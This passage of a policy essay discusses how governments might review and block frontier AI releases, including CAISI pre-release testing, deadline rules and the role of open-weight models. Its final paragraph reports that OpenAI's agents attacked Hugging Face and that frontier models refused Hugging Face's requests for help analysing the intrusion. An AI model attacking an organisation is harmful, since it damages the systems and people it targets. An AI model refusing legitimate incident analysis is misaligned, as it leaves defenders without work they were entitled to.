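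The June order shows how much discretion a government can have without a settled procedure. Anthropic says the letter didn't explain the security concern in detail and that it had received only verbal evidence. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Both companies then pushed for a formal review process, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Large companies can afford such a process more easily than small ones, which is a reason to keep its costs down.

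Legislators can limit the evaluator as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that requires CAISI to test each frontier model before release but doesn't let it block the release. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may go ahead. The deadline stops officials from delaying a company indefinitely, but it also means an understaffed agency provides little protection. The plan relies on private assessors, though the paper suggests government testers could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories.

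The rule for a missed deadline could depend on the kind of release. A hosted model might be released anyway, because its developer can still withdraw it, while open weights would wait until the tests were finished. To stop officials from using the wait as an unofficial ban, the law could require them to give written reasons for the delay and let developers appeal to a court. Regulated source also requires that any organisation meeting the published standards be allowed in. That safeguard would fail if only the richest companies could meet the standards.

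A good open model also limits what any gatekeeper can do. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, safeguards on the frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the intrusion, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hugging Face's staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. They needed a model that was good enough for the job and that nobody could deny them, even if it wasn't the strongest in the world.
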